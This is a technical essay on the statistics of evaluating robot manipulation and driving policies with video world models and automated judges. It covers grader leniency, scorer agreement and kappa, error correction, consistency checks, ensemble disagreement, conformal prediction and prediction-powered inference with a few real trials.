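GPT-4o receives one frame per second and grades each half of the 30-second rollout separately. The final score is the higher of the two, and the program skips the second half if the first shows a success. A robot that puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off could still score 5. Taking the higher score also makes lenient errors more common. If GPT-4o wrongly and independently passed 10% of failed halves, it would pass 1 − 0.9² = 19% of failed rollouts.

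Jeon and colleagues briefly compared GPT-4o's grades with human grades on about 100 rollouts. GPT-4o's grades averaged about one point higher. The researchers don't report how often the grades agreed. In some of their examples, GPT-4o gave a 4 or 5 to a rollout in which the scene had hardly changed.

The leniency can't be the same on every rollout, because a rollout that people score 5 has no room for a higher grade. The extra points must go to rollouts that people score lower, which weak policies produce more often, so the leniency probably narrows the gaps between policies. Unlike a uniform increase, this can affect the ranking. It evidently did little harm to the order of these eight policies, but it could matter more for policies that are closely matched.

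### A scale that puts the outcome above the looks

Ma and colleagues built the benchmark WMBench alongside their world model, GigaWorld-1. Annotators compared each generated rollout with a real one and graded the world model's prediction rather than the policy's performance.

| | Clean, realistic video | Flawed video |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong outcome | 1 | 0 |

A video of a failed grasp can earn a 3 if the real robot also failed. Three annotators graded each rollout independently, and a senior annotator made spot checks.

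Ma and colleagues sampled 324,000 short simulated segments from the entries of more than 100 teams in a public competition. The paper's abstract describes these segments as policy rollouts. The policy did act in closed loop, but a complete episode took about 20 to 30 segments. People graded the complete episodes, so they graded between about 10,800 and 16,200 rollouts, still far more than in any of the robot comparisons above.

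For a single video, the right outcome always beats good looks. This isn't true of averages. Each grade is equal to two points for a right outcome plus one point for a clean video, so a world model's average grade is

2 × (share of right outcomes) + (share of clean videos).

A world model that is right half the time and always produces clean videos has the same average score, 2, as one that is always right but always produces flawed videos. A developer who wants to evaluate policies would much prefer the second model, and should ask for separate figures on how often a model is right and how often its videos are clean.

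The comparison with a single real run also limits how well even a perfect world model can do. If a policy succeeds with probability p from some starting point, two real runs from there have the same outcome with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.58 for p = 0.7. A world model that reproduced the policy's chances exactly would therefore produce a different outcome from the real run in 42% of these rollouts.

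### Agreement that a constant answer could match

To avoid grading everything by hand, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to reproduce human grades. On more than 5,000 videos, it matched the human grade 87.8% of the time. It was one grade off in 11.4% of cases and two grades off in 0.8%. They call this "near-perfect agreement", but being one grade off can be a serious error, because the step from 1 to 2 separates a wrong outcome from a right one.

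It is also hard to interpret 87.8% without knowing how often people gave the commonest grade. If they gave 85% of the videos a 2, a scorer that always answered 2 would do almost as well. Ma and colleagues give no such baseline, but they do report a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

κ = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference if the grades were paired at random).

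The observed mean squared difference is 0.114 × 1² + 0.008 × 2², or about 0.147. The kappa of 0.73 then implies a difference of about 0.55 for random pairs, so the grades had a standard deviation of only about half a point. Depending on how the grades were distributed, always giving the most common grade could have matched the human grades from about half the time to more than 90% of the time. But a constant answer would have a kappa of zero, so the scorer clearly follows some of the differences that people noticed.

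It is less clear what the scorer's output depends on. Ma and colleagues say its input is the generated video from three cameras and a prompt about the task, and they don't mention the real recording. Without that recording, a scorer can't check whether the predicted outcome is right. It can only learn which kinds of video tend to get good grades, and those patterns may not hold for a new task or a new world model.

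A high rate of agreement with a human grader can be weak evidence that a scorer works, as a study of text shows. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used a language model with web search to decide whether citations written by other models were real. On 50 citations that Naboulsi had checked by hand, the whole procedure was right 96% of the time. But 44 of the 50 were real, so always answering "real" would have been right 88% of the time. The two methods differed on only four citations, and the language-model procedure was right on all four. If each method were equally likely to be right whenever they differed, one of them would be right on all four with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. This is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the test couldn't distinguish the procedure from the constant answer.

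Naboulsi then checked 150 citations from a different collection, deliberately including more fabricated ones. The procedure's weighted accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for the constant answer. The procedure was right and the constant answer wrong on 57 citations, while the reverse was true on 21, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The second check is therefore better evidence that the scorer works, even though its accuracy was lower. However, one person supplied all the labels in both checks. SkeLAM, like the procedure in the first check, was right less often than a constant answer would have been.

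### Measures and labels that follow appearance

Ma and colleagues also asked which automatic measures of video quality could substitute for the human grades. They calculated each measure's correlation with the grades across the competition entries.

| Automatic measure | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| Objects keep their appearance from frame to frame | 0.88 |
| Depth, lighting and overlap look plausible | 0.86 |
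| The video matches the instruction | 0.84 |
| Written descriptions of the real and generated videos match | 0.11 |
| Contact and force look plausible | −0.11 |
| Surface textures stay stable | −0.42 |
| The background stays stable | −0.45 |

The correlations for stability are negative because a world model that ignores the robot's actions and generates a still picture has a perfectly stable background. Ma and colleagues attribute the result for contact and force to the vision-language model that supplied those scores, because such models still assess physical realism poorly. This suggests that any scorer that has to determine whether a grasp was firm may also be unreliable.

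The high correlations also need careful interpretation. The human grade includes a point for clean video, so measures of visual quality would correlate with it even if they were unrelated to outcomes. A world model that wrongly showed every failure as a success would also score very well on matching the instruction. These measures can help discard poor world models, but they don't show that a particular prediction is correct.

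The headline result for GigaWorld-1 depends on measures of this kind. Ma and colleagues trained it on about 13,000 hours of video, mostly of robots, and gave it a memory that always keeps the first frame. On their "core evaluator-alignment metric", they report a 14.9% improvement over Wan 2.2, a general-purpose video model, and 11.6% over Cosmos-Predict2.5, the strongest rival they tested. But this metric is an average of six automatic measures, and one of them, the match between written descriptions, hardly tracked the human grades.

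A more relevant test compared predicted and real success rates on four tasks, including putting a banana in a basket and folding paper boxes. The competition models often predicted too many successes because their videos looked plausible even when the policy's actions were poor. GigaWorld-1's predictions were closer to the real rates.

Human labels can be predictable from features that shouldn't matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined public sets of paired chatbot answers that researchers use to test language-model judges. They trained simple programs to predict the preferred answer in each pair from surface features alone, such as length, punctuation and formatting. On four sets, the programs were right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure was for MT-Bench, whose labels are votes by people, so a judge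 could agree with about two thirds of those votes without understanding either answer.

This is a problem of construct validity, or whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues propose testing whether a judge's verdict stays the same when an edit changes only the style, and changes when an edit alters the property being judged. They tried this on seven language models that judged whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. The models kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that people had decided made a claim overreach.

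Those figures are for text and don't measure how often video scorers fail, but the same test would be easy to apply to video. A developer could edit a video so that the cup ends up beside the bowl instead of in it, and check whether the grade changes. Changing the colour of the tablecloth shouldn't affect the grade. A program that measures only blur and the amount of movement could show how well appearance predicts the human grades. GPT-4o gave high scores to scenes that had hardly changed, which suggests that it would fail some of these tests.

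### Correcting for known errors

If people have graded some of the videos, a developer can estimate the scorer's error rates and correct for them. The first section gave the reported pass rate as q = f + (h − f)·p, where p is the true share of successes, and the scorer passes a share h of the successes (its true-positive rate) and a share f of the failures (its false-positive rate). Solving for p gives

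p = (q − f) / (h − f).

Suppose the scorer passes half the videos, with h = 0.9 and f = 0.2. Then p = (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.43. This is the share of generated videos that actually show success, and it equals the robot's real success rate only if the world model adds no error.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It is sensitive to errors in h and f. If the pass rate comes from 1,000 videos, and h and f come from 50 successes and 50 failures graded by people, the 95% interval for p runs from about 0.32 to 0.54. The estimate can also fall below 0, which is impossible for a proportion. For example, a reported pass rate of 0.15 would give p = −0.07.

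*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this instability by estimating all three rates together and using the human labels to keep the scorer's error rates within a plausible range. The method can also estimate separate error rates for cases where the scorer is more or less confident. In tests on language models, this version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative tested, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

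Shen and colleagues assume that all the outputs come from one model under test. When several policies are tested, a single correction for all of them can be badly wrong. For example, if policy B often stops with the object close to its target, its failures look like successes, and the scorer might pass 40% of those failures.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported pass rate | 0.50 | 0.55 |
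| True-positive rate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| False-positive rate | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Estimate with A's error rates for both | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Estimate with each policy's own error rates | 0.43 | 0.30 |

If the correction uses the same error rates for both policies, it ranks B first, although A is clearly better. The corrected score always increases with q, so the correction can't change the scorer's ranking. To correct the ranking, the developer needs separate error rates for each policy. Estimating these requires human grades for each policy, unless the developer infers the rates from agreement among several scorers, which requires its own assumptions.

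Naboulsi's study shows how much uneven errors can matter. It compared a prompt that asked for citations with one that asked only for a long answer. An early stage of the procedure had accepted some fabricated citations as real, and 26.4% of the answers to the citation prompt were exposed to this error, compared with 14.6% of the long answers. When Naboulsi re-checked the accepted citations, the estimated gap in fabrication between the prompts rose from 12.6 to 28.4 percentage points.

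Error rates can also change over time. Partway through the same study, the share of citations that the language model called fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of material had hardly changed. A developer who uses the scorer for months should measure h and f more than once.

Any errors in the human labels also carry over into the corrected rate. If people tend to pass clean videos and fail blurred ones, the corrected rate will reflect that preference.

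### What people can't see in a generated video

Human graders can only judge what a video shows. *Physical AI* points out that an image can reveal an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain. In its example of a robot washing a cup, the right movements don't establish that the cup is clean. A person and a language model can therefore agree completely about such a video and both be wrong.

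Even when the picture is clear, agreement with human graders shows only that the scorer read the video correctly. In the DreamTrue experiment, people graded all the videos, but the outcome in 39 of the 240 generated by Ctrl-World differed from the true outcome. A scorer that always agreed with those people would have been wrong on the same 39 videos. Better graders wouldn't help with the mug whose cracked handle looks sound either, because a video of a safe lift does show a success, even if the real handle would break. WMBench's annotators could detect such errors because they could compare each generated run with a real one, which isn't possible for a policy that has never run.

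## Checks that need no real outcome

Without running the robot, developers can check whether two predicted videos contradict each other or whether a video contradicts the command that produced it. They still need a real run for comparison to tell whether a single predicted video is right.

### Testing a relation instead of an answer

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, considered a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives different distances for the two directions, at least one is wrong. In their example, a faulty program reports a plausible distance of 34. Testing the reverse route and parts of the route exposes the fault without anyone having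 to work out the right distance. They called the method metamorphic testing because the tester derives new test cases from old ones.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to AI systems that may be better at a task than any person who could grade them. They write a check as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …),

where f is the model, P is a relation between its inputs, and Q is a relation that the right answers must then satisfy. A violation proves that the model is wrong on at least one of the inputs, but not which one.

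Their main example is Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than people. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and no person can say what the right rating is. But rotating or reflecting the board can't change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Fluri and colleagues rotated and reflected 200,000 such positions. Leela's ratings of the original and transformed versions differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Searching for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, so a developer who tests a world model only on randomly chosen scenes may miss most of its worst contradictions.

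Leela beats people despite these errors, so a violation doesn't make a judge useless, particularly for ranking. The judge's usefulness depends on how often violations occur and whether they affect some policies more than others.

### Relations for a world model

A developer can write similar rules for a robot's world model.

| Change to the input | What must hold | When the rule itself may be wrong |
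|---|---|---|
| Mirror the scene, the instruction and the actions | The success rate stays the same | The robot or its cameras aren't symmetrical |
| Keep the gripper open throughout the grasp | The object doesn't rise | The open fingers can hook or scoop up the object |
| Change the wall behind the robot | The success rate stays the same | The new wall changes the lighting or hides an object |

These rules concern fixed actions, so the developer should test them in open loop. In closed loop, the policy receives the altered images and may act differently. Changing the background affected the real policy in the Veo experiments, so a change in the judge's closed-loop score may be correct.

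Video generators are also random, so one success and one failure don't prove a contradiction. The developer has to compare success rates over many rollouts. If a scene gives 60% success and its mirror image gives 40%, with 50 rollouts each, the gap is only about twice its standard error.

A rule that is too strict will reject correct videos. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) instructs its scorer, a Gemini model, to credit an object's movement only while the gripper is visibly touching and moving it. This rule catches a common fault in generated video, where an object glides to its goal by itself. The instructions state that the simulated environment has no momentum. But on a real table, a ball keeps rolling after a push, and the same rule would reject an accurate video of it.

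Language models can draft such rules, but people still need to check them, according to a study of nine software systems cited in *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026). That paper applies the method to conventional engineering simulations.

### Withholding the grasp

The open-gripper rule targets the overoptimism of world models trained mostly on successful demonstrations. *GroundedDream* explains why this overoptimism is serious in closed loop. If the gripper misses an object but the video shows the object rising, the policy may start to carry it, and the rest of the rollout follows from a grasp that never happened.

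Liao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation*, built a system that makes this easy to test. Simple hand-written rules calculate how the robot and the objects move. The system draws the result as a rough video, and a video model turns that into a realistic one. The researchers can then alter the rough video and check whether the realistic one follows it. In one example where they held the gripper open, the cup stayed on the table in one video model's output but was lifted anyway in another's.

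In a larger test on recordings from the DROID dataset, Liao and colleagues froze the objects in the rough video while the arm moved as recorded. For rigid objects, this cut the share of videos showing a lift from 42% to 10% with the video model MiniMax-H3, but only from 57% to 49% with another video model, LTX-2.3. LTX-2.3 seems to infer the grasp from the arm's motion. They had fine-tuned both models on the same episodes, so the difference probably comes from the models as they were before fine-tuning.

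Freezing the objects tests whether the video follows the simulation, not whether it follows physics, because a real cup held between closed fingers would rise with them. This check also requires a simulated state, which most video world models lack, but holding the gripper open works with any world model that accepts gripper commands.

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to six ways of spoiling a successful action sequence, including too little grip force, an early release and a tilted wrist. It measures optimism bias, the share of spoiled sequences for which the world model still shows a success, which should be zero. In a pilot study, people graded videos from four models, and the biases in the published table range from 15% to 50%. The exact figures are uncertain, because the bias for the video generator Happy Horse is 62.1% in the text but 35.7% in the table.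 By either figure, Happy Horse often showed success where the actions should have failed, although graders found 96.6% of its videos physically plausible.

Yang and colleagues infer from basic physics, without running real trials, that the spoiled actions would fail. This inference is safe for an open gripper but less so for a tilted wrist, since a robot might tilt a cup slightly and still deliver it. A world model that correctly predicted this success would get a worse score.

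*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes a check that requires even fewer assumptions, which is to start two rollouts from the same point, change one action, and measure how often the outcome changes. A world model that produces the same video whatever the robot does can't be used to compare policies. But the outcome may change in the wrong direction, and *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) warns that sensitivity to actions doesn't establish physical understanding.

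Checking the size and direction of the change requires true outcomes. The metric in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) compares the effects of different actions from exactly the same starting state, so for now it can be used only in simulation.

### Two driving models, Vista and Epona

In driving, a developer can compare a predicted video with the path the model was told to follow. Oefinger and colleagues did this for two world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They chose 400 clips from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, with 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. Each world model generated video of a drive along a commanded path. Another model, the ACT-Estimator, then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the video.

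The team also measured image quality with the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares statistical features of generated and real footage. A variant, CD-FVD, responds more strongly to faults in motion. Lower scores are better on both.

| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| CD-FVD | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
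| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded end point | 8% | 28% |
| Longest tested duration with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista had better image quality than Epona but followed commands less well. Random guessing would match the commanded manoeuvre 12.5% of the time, and both models did better than that, so both respond to commands. Vista trailed Epona by 21 percentage points, about six times the standard error of the difference. Vista's average error also passed the limit of 1.8 metres (half the width of a US traffic lane) in about half the time that Epona's took.

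A developer who chose a judge by image quality would therefore have picked the one that responds less accurately to a policy's actions. The reversal depends partly on the measure of quality, since Epona scored slightly better on a third measure, which compares the shapes of generated and real paths.

Oefinger and colleagues checked the ACT-Estimator before relying on it. On real clips it recovered the car's path with an average error of 0.77 metres, and their scoring reproduced a published result for Vista. However, they scored Vista videos released with an earlier benchmark, but generated the Epona videos themselves through an adapter. They also tested only two models, so they can't say how often image quality and command-following diverge.

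A world model can follow a command without correctly predicting its consequences. If the road is icy and the commanded curve is too sharp, a real car will slide off the path. A model that shows the car sliding will score worse on this test than one that keeps it on the path. The test can expose a model that ignores its commands, but a good score is weak evidence that the predicted drive would be safe.

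### Recovering the actions from the video

Tseng and colleagues built a similar check into their table-clearing judge, SC3-Eval, and used it to stop rollouts that were going wrong. They trained one network both to generate frames from actions and to estimate actions from frames.

1. The policy receives the current images and proposes 25 actions, at ten actions per second.
2. The network takes the first 24 actions and generates 24 frames for each of three cameras.
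3. The program keeps the first 16 frames, and the network estimates from them which 16 actions the robot made.
4. The program calculates the average distance between the commanded actions a_i and the recovered actions â_i:

   U = (1/16) · Σ ‖a_i − â_i‖.

5. If U is above 0.02, the rollout stops. Otherwise, the program adds the 16 frames to the policy's observations and returns to the first step.

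Each action is seven numbers that describe the gripper's movement, rotation and width. If the policy commands a move to the left and the generated arm stays still, the recovered actions will be close to zero and U will be large. In one example, U passed the threshold in round 10 of 14, before the visible drift had built up.

Tseng and colleagues give only indirect evidence of how closely U tracks the error in individual rollouts. They varied the threshold and measured how well the judge's scores agreed with real trials, both on the familiar task and on the reversed task, which was not in the training recordings.

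| Threshold for U | Rollouts stopped | Correlation, familiar task | MMRV, familiar task | Correlation, reversed task | MMRV, reversed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stopping | 0% | 0.956 | 0.093 | 0.853 | 0.197 |
| 0.05 | 2.21% | 0.974 | 0.027 | 0.881 | 0.170 |
| 0.02 | 4.88% | 0.984 | 0.022 | 0.870 | 0.171 |
| 0.01 | 10.22% | 0.941 | 0.101 | 0.902 | 0.159 |

Stopping a few rollouts improved agreement on both tasks. The strictest threshold made agreement on the familiar task worse than it was with no stopping, probably because it cut off rollouts that the model would have continued correctly. If a rollout stops before the robot has moved an object, that object counts as a failure.

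This is modest evidence that U identifies bad rollouts. The study had about 255 closed-loop rollouts, so a threshold of 0.02 stopped only about a dozen, and each task had only a few policies. Tseng and colleagues tuned the threshold on 30 separate trajectories, but they also cite the results in this table to explain why they chose 0.02.

They call U an "empirical reliability indicator", not a calibrated error probability, so a value of 0.02 doesn't mean that the rollout has a 2% chance of being wrong. The network learned to recover actions from real frames, but during a rollout it receives generated ones, where its estimates may be less accurate. A large U can therefore reflect a mistake in recovering the actions rather than in the video. Converting U into a probability would require real trials to measure how often rollouts with each value of U are wrong.

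The signal also reflects the robot's motion more than the object's. If the arm in the generated frames moves exactly as commanded, U may stay low even when the cup rises after the fingers missed it. Because the same network generates the frames and recovers the actions, one mistake may affect both. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of safety research on world models, warns that shared data and internal representations can make the parts of such a system fail together.

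### Ensemble disagreement and conformal prediction

Disagreement between world models is another warning signal. To measure it, developers train several models on the same logs, each from a different random start, and give them the same images and actions. The models should make similar predictions where the logs contain plenty of similar cases, but their random differences should lead to different predictions elsewhere. Developers have long used this ensemble disagreement when training policies inside learned models, and some methods end a predicted rollout when it gets too high. Tseng and colleagues chose action recovery instead, partly because an ensemble requires extra training.

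Disagreement between models can reveal only the errors they don't share. Suppose model m predicts that a cup will end up at x + B + e_m, where x is the true position, B is an error that all the models share, and e_m is the model's own random error. The spread of the predictions depends only on the e_m terms. If five models predict 29, 30, 30, 30 and 31 centimetres when the cup would really end up at 40, they nearly agree but are all about 10 centimetres off. Models trained on the same logs are likely to share errors of this kind, so high disagreement is a better reason to distrust a rollout than low disagreement is to trust it.

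The size of the spread also has no fixed meaning, so somebody has to decide how much is too much. Conformal prediction is a way to set the limit with a guarantee. The developer calculates a warning score, such as ensemble disagreement, for n rollouts from familiar conditions. To limit false alarms to a share α, the developer sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and sets the limit at number

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

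where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 rollouts and α = 0.1, the limit is the 90th lowest score. If the next rollout comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore exceeds the limit with a probability of at most 10%.

This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning the 100 rollouts would have been equally likely to arrive in any other order. It makes no assumption about how the world model works or how its errors are distributed. A new policy usually breaks exchangeability because it leads the world model into different situations. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) finds a similar problem with judges of AI agents, whose error rates can't in general carry over from one agent to another.

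Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee limits only the rate of false alarms. An alarm that goes off at random 10% of the time would satisfy it without detecting anything. Conformal prediction can also put a margin of error around the judge's scores, but this requires the true outcomes of the calibration rollouts.

The two methods can work together, with the ensemble supplying the score and conformal prediction setting the limit. One level of Oefinger and colleagues' admissibility ladder requires detecting conditions outside a judge's declared envelope. They suggest both methods for this, but add that no reliable general method exists yet.

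### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A developer who has several judges can compare their verdicts. If two judges disagree on 20% of rollouts, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 20% and at least one judge is wrong on 10% or more. However, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that two experts who always agree could both be right every time or both be wrong every time.

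Simple totals of verdicts can show that a judge is inaccurate. In one of Corrada-Emmanuel's examples, the creators of a benchmark and GPT-4 compared the same 25 pairs of chatbot answers. The creators called ten pairs ties, and GPT-4 called three. Corrada-Emmanuel shows from each grader's totals alone that, whatever the right answers were, at least one grader scored no better than about 46% on at least one type of verdict.

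With three judges and stronger assumptions, we can estimate each judge's accuracy from how often they agree. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to combine unreliable labels for training data. Let each verdict v be +1 for success or −1 for failure, and let the unknown truth Y take the same values. The product v·Y is +1 when the judge is right and −1 when it is wrong. If a is the average of this product, the judge's accuracy is (1 + a)/2. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, a is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

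Nobody can observe Y, but Y² is always 1, so the product of two judges' verdicts is

v₁·v₂ = (v₁·Y)·(v₂·Y).

If the judges' errors are independent, the average of the right-hand side is a₁·a₂. Three judges give three such averages, which is enough to solve for all three unknowns. For the first judge,

a₁ = √[avg(v₁v₂) · avg(v₁v₃) / avg(v₂v₃)],

assuming that the judges are better than chance. If all three averages are 0.64, then a = √(0.64 · 0.64 / 0.64) = 0.8, and each judge is 90% accurate. If the averages are 0.72 for judges 1 and 2, 0.54 for judges 1 and 3, and 0.48 for judges 2 and 3, their accuracies are 95%, 90% and 80%.

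This simple version also assumes symmetric errors: each judge is equally accurate on real successes and real failures. Three judges that mark every video as a failure always agree, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 100%, even though they miss every success. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) relaxes this assumption by using the covariance between judges' verdicts to rank them by balanced accuracy, but it still requires their errors to be independent.

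The most important assumption is that the judges make their errors independently. Three copies of one 70% accurate judge always agree, so the formula rates them as perfect. Partial copying also inflates the estimated accuracy. For 70% accurate judges, a (the mean of v·Y) is 0.4 and the variance of v·Y is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If their errors have a correlation of r, the average product of two verdicts is 0.16 + 0.84·r.

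| Correlation between the judges' errors | True accuracy | Accuracy the formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 88% |
| 1 | 70% | 100% |

Correlations of this size are realistic. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 language models on true and false claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between two models' errors on the false ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Using a different type of judge may not lower the correlation. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a specialised decision model, though the human raters may have disagreed on some of those cases.

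Medical researchers use related methods when no perfect test for a disease exists. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tests often share errors because they measure the same substance in the body. A simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming that tests err independently biases the estimated accuracies, but is still much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect.

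Three scorers that grade the same video from a world model will all tend to repeat that model's mistakes. To learn anything about real outcomes, the developer also needs separate world models, but these often start from the same video generators or train on the same public robot data, so they may share mistakes too.

Gorbett and colleagues show that developers can detect some shared errors without assuming independence. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose the models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those pairs they also both accept the true one. The six contradictions prove that they share errors on at least 6% of the false claims. In the other four pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the check misses the shared error.

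A developer could do the same with two video scorers by asking separately whether the cup ended up inside the bowl and whether it ended up outside. Training the scorers to answer such pairs consistently could remove the contradictions without correcting the wrong answers.

### Consistently wrong judges

Making a model more consistent in one way may not make it more accurate, or even more consistent in other ways. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. The rate of serious contradictions between its answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the rate between its answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who trains a world model to pass the mirror test should therefore keep other tests out of training.

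Consistency can still be evidence of accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that forecasters' results on some checks correlated strongly with their accuracy on questions with known outcomes. A developer could look for a similar correlation among world-model judges in environments with known answers, but would have to assume that it also holds in the environment where the answers are missing.

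Passing a set of checks is stronger evidence that a judge is good when fewer bad judges also pass. Suppose that half of all candidate judges are good, and that 90% of good judges and 60% of bad ones pass. A pass then raises the chance that a judge is good from 50% to 60%, and a failure lowers it to 20%. More checks help only if they catch bad judges that the earlier checks missed.

A world model can pass all of these checks and still be a bad judge. If it wrongly predicts that the mug's cracked handle will hold, it will predict a safe lift in the original scene, in its mirror image and against any background. It will still correctly predict that the mug stays on the table when the gripper stays open. The predicted arm also moves as commanded, so the actions recovered from the prediction match the commands. One real lift by the handle would probably expose the error.

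## Correcting and auditing the judge with a few real trials

One real lift would show what happens to only one mug, so to measure the judge's average error, a developer needs paired trials in a random sample of the conditions the policy will face. A few dozen of these trials can correct a predicted success rate. Real trials can also show whether the judge's top-ranked policy deserves its score, but they require a different kind of sample.

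### Adding the judge's average error

Suppose a developer wants to know one policy's real success rate. The developer draws n starting conditions at random and runs a paired trial in each, which gives a real outcome Y and a predicted outcome f, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The developer then draws N more conditions and runs only the world model in them. Prediction-powered inference estimates the success rate as

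θ = f̄_N + (Ȳ − f̄_n),

where f̄_N is the average of the N further predictions, and Ȳ and f̄_n are the average real and predicted outcomes in the paired trials. The bracket is the average correction. Over many repetitions f̄_N and f̄_n have the same average, so they cancel and leave the real success rate. This works however bad the judge is, and it corrects the errors of the world model and the scorer together.

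Suppose 50 paired trials turn out like this:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 27 | 8 |
| Predicted failure | 2 | 13 |

The judge and the robot disagree in ten of the 50 trials. The judge's prediction is too high in eight and too low in two, so the average correction is (2 − 8)/50 = −0.12. If the policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 further predicted rollouts, the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58.

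The 50 real trials alone also give 29/50 = 0.58, so it may not be obvious what the 1,000 predictions add. It helps to write the estimate as Ȳ + (f̄_N − f̄_n). If the judge had predicted 76% success in the paired trials and 70% elsewhere, the 50 starting conditions would probably have been easier than average, and the method would lower the real rate by six points. The predictions correct for luck in the draw of starting conditions, which makes the estimate less variable. Its variance is

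Var(θ) = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

Here Var(f) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The difference Y − f is 1 or −1 in 20% of trials and averages −0.12, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.186. The total variance of the estimate is 0.0039, compared with 0.58 × 0.42/50 = 0.0049 for the real trials alone. It would take about 62 real trials to match 0.0039 without the judge.

The method can do better by trusting the predictions only partly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write the estimate as Ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄_n) and give the weight with the lowest variance:

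λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(f)].

In the example λ is 0.61, and the 50 trials are worth about 75.

| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of real trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real trials alone | 7.0 points | 50 |
| With 1,000 predictions | 6.3 points | 62 |
| With 1,000 predictions and the tuned weight | 5.7 points | 75 |
| With unlimited predictions and the tuned weight | 5.6 points | 77 |

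The last row shows that more computing soon stops helping. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 paired trials, and only more real trials can reduce it. Even with the tuned weight, two policies with 50 paired trials each would have to differ by about 16 points for the gap to be statistically significant. The method is therefore better suited to roughly estimating a success rate than to ranking similar policies.

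The correction also depends on choosing the real trials at random. If a laboratory runs its real trials on tidy tables and its additional predictions on cluttered ones, the correction will be wrong for the cluttered tables. Laboratories cannot make the correction for tasks where real trials are unsafe.

### Savings on a real robot

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues tried this on a robot arm with a method called SureSim. They used a classical physics simulator, ManiSkill3, and left video world models to future work. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They tested how well one policy, trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, handled other objects. Each trial used one object, and its score was the average over five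 starting positions, on a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit.

With 60 paired trials and 700 further simulated objects, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. The method saved a little over 25% of the real trials, so 60 paired trials gave about the same precision as 80 real trials alone. For a second policy, a general-purpose model called π0 that the team had fine-tuned on seven objects, it saved just over 20%. The further simulations stopped helping after about 500.

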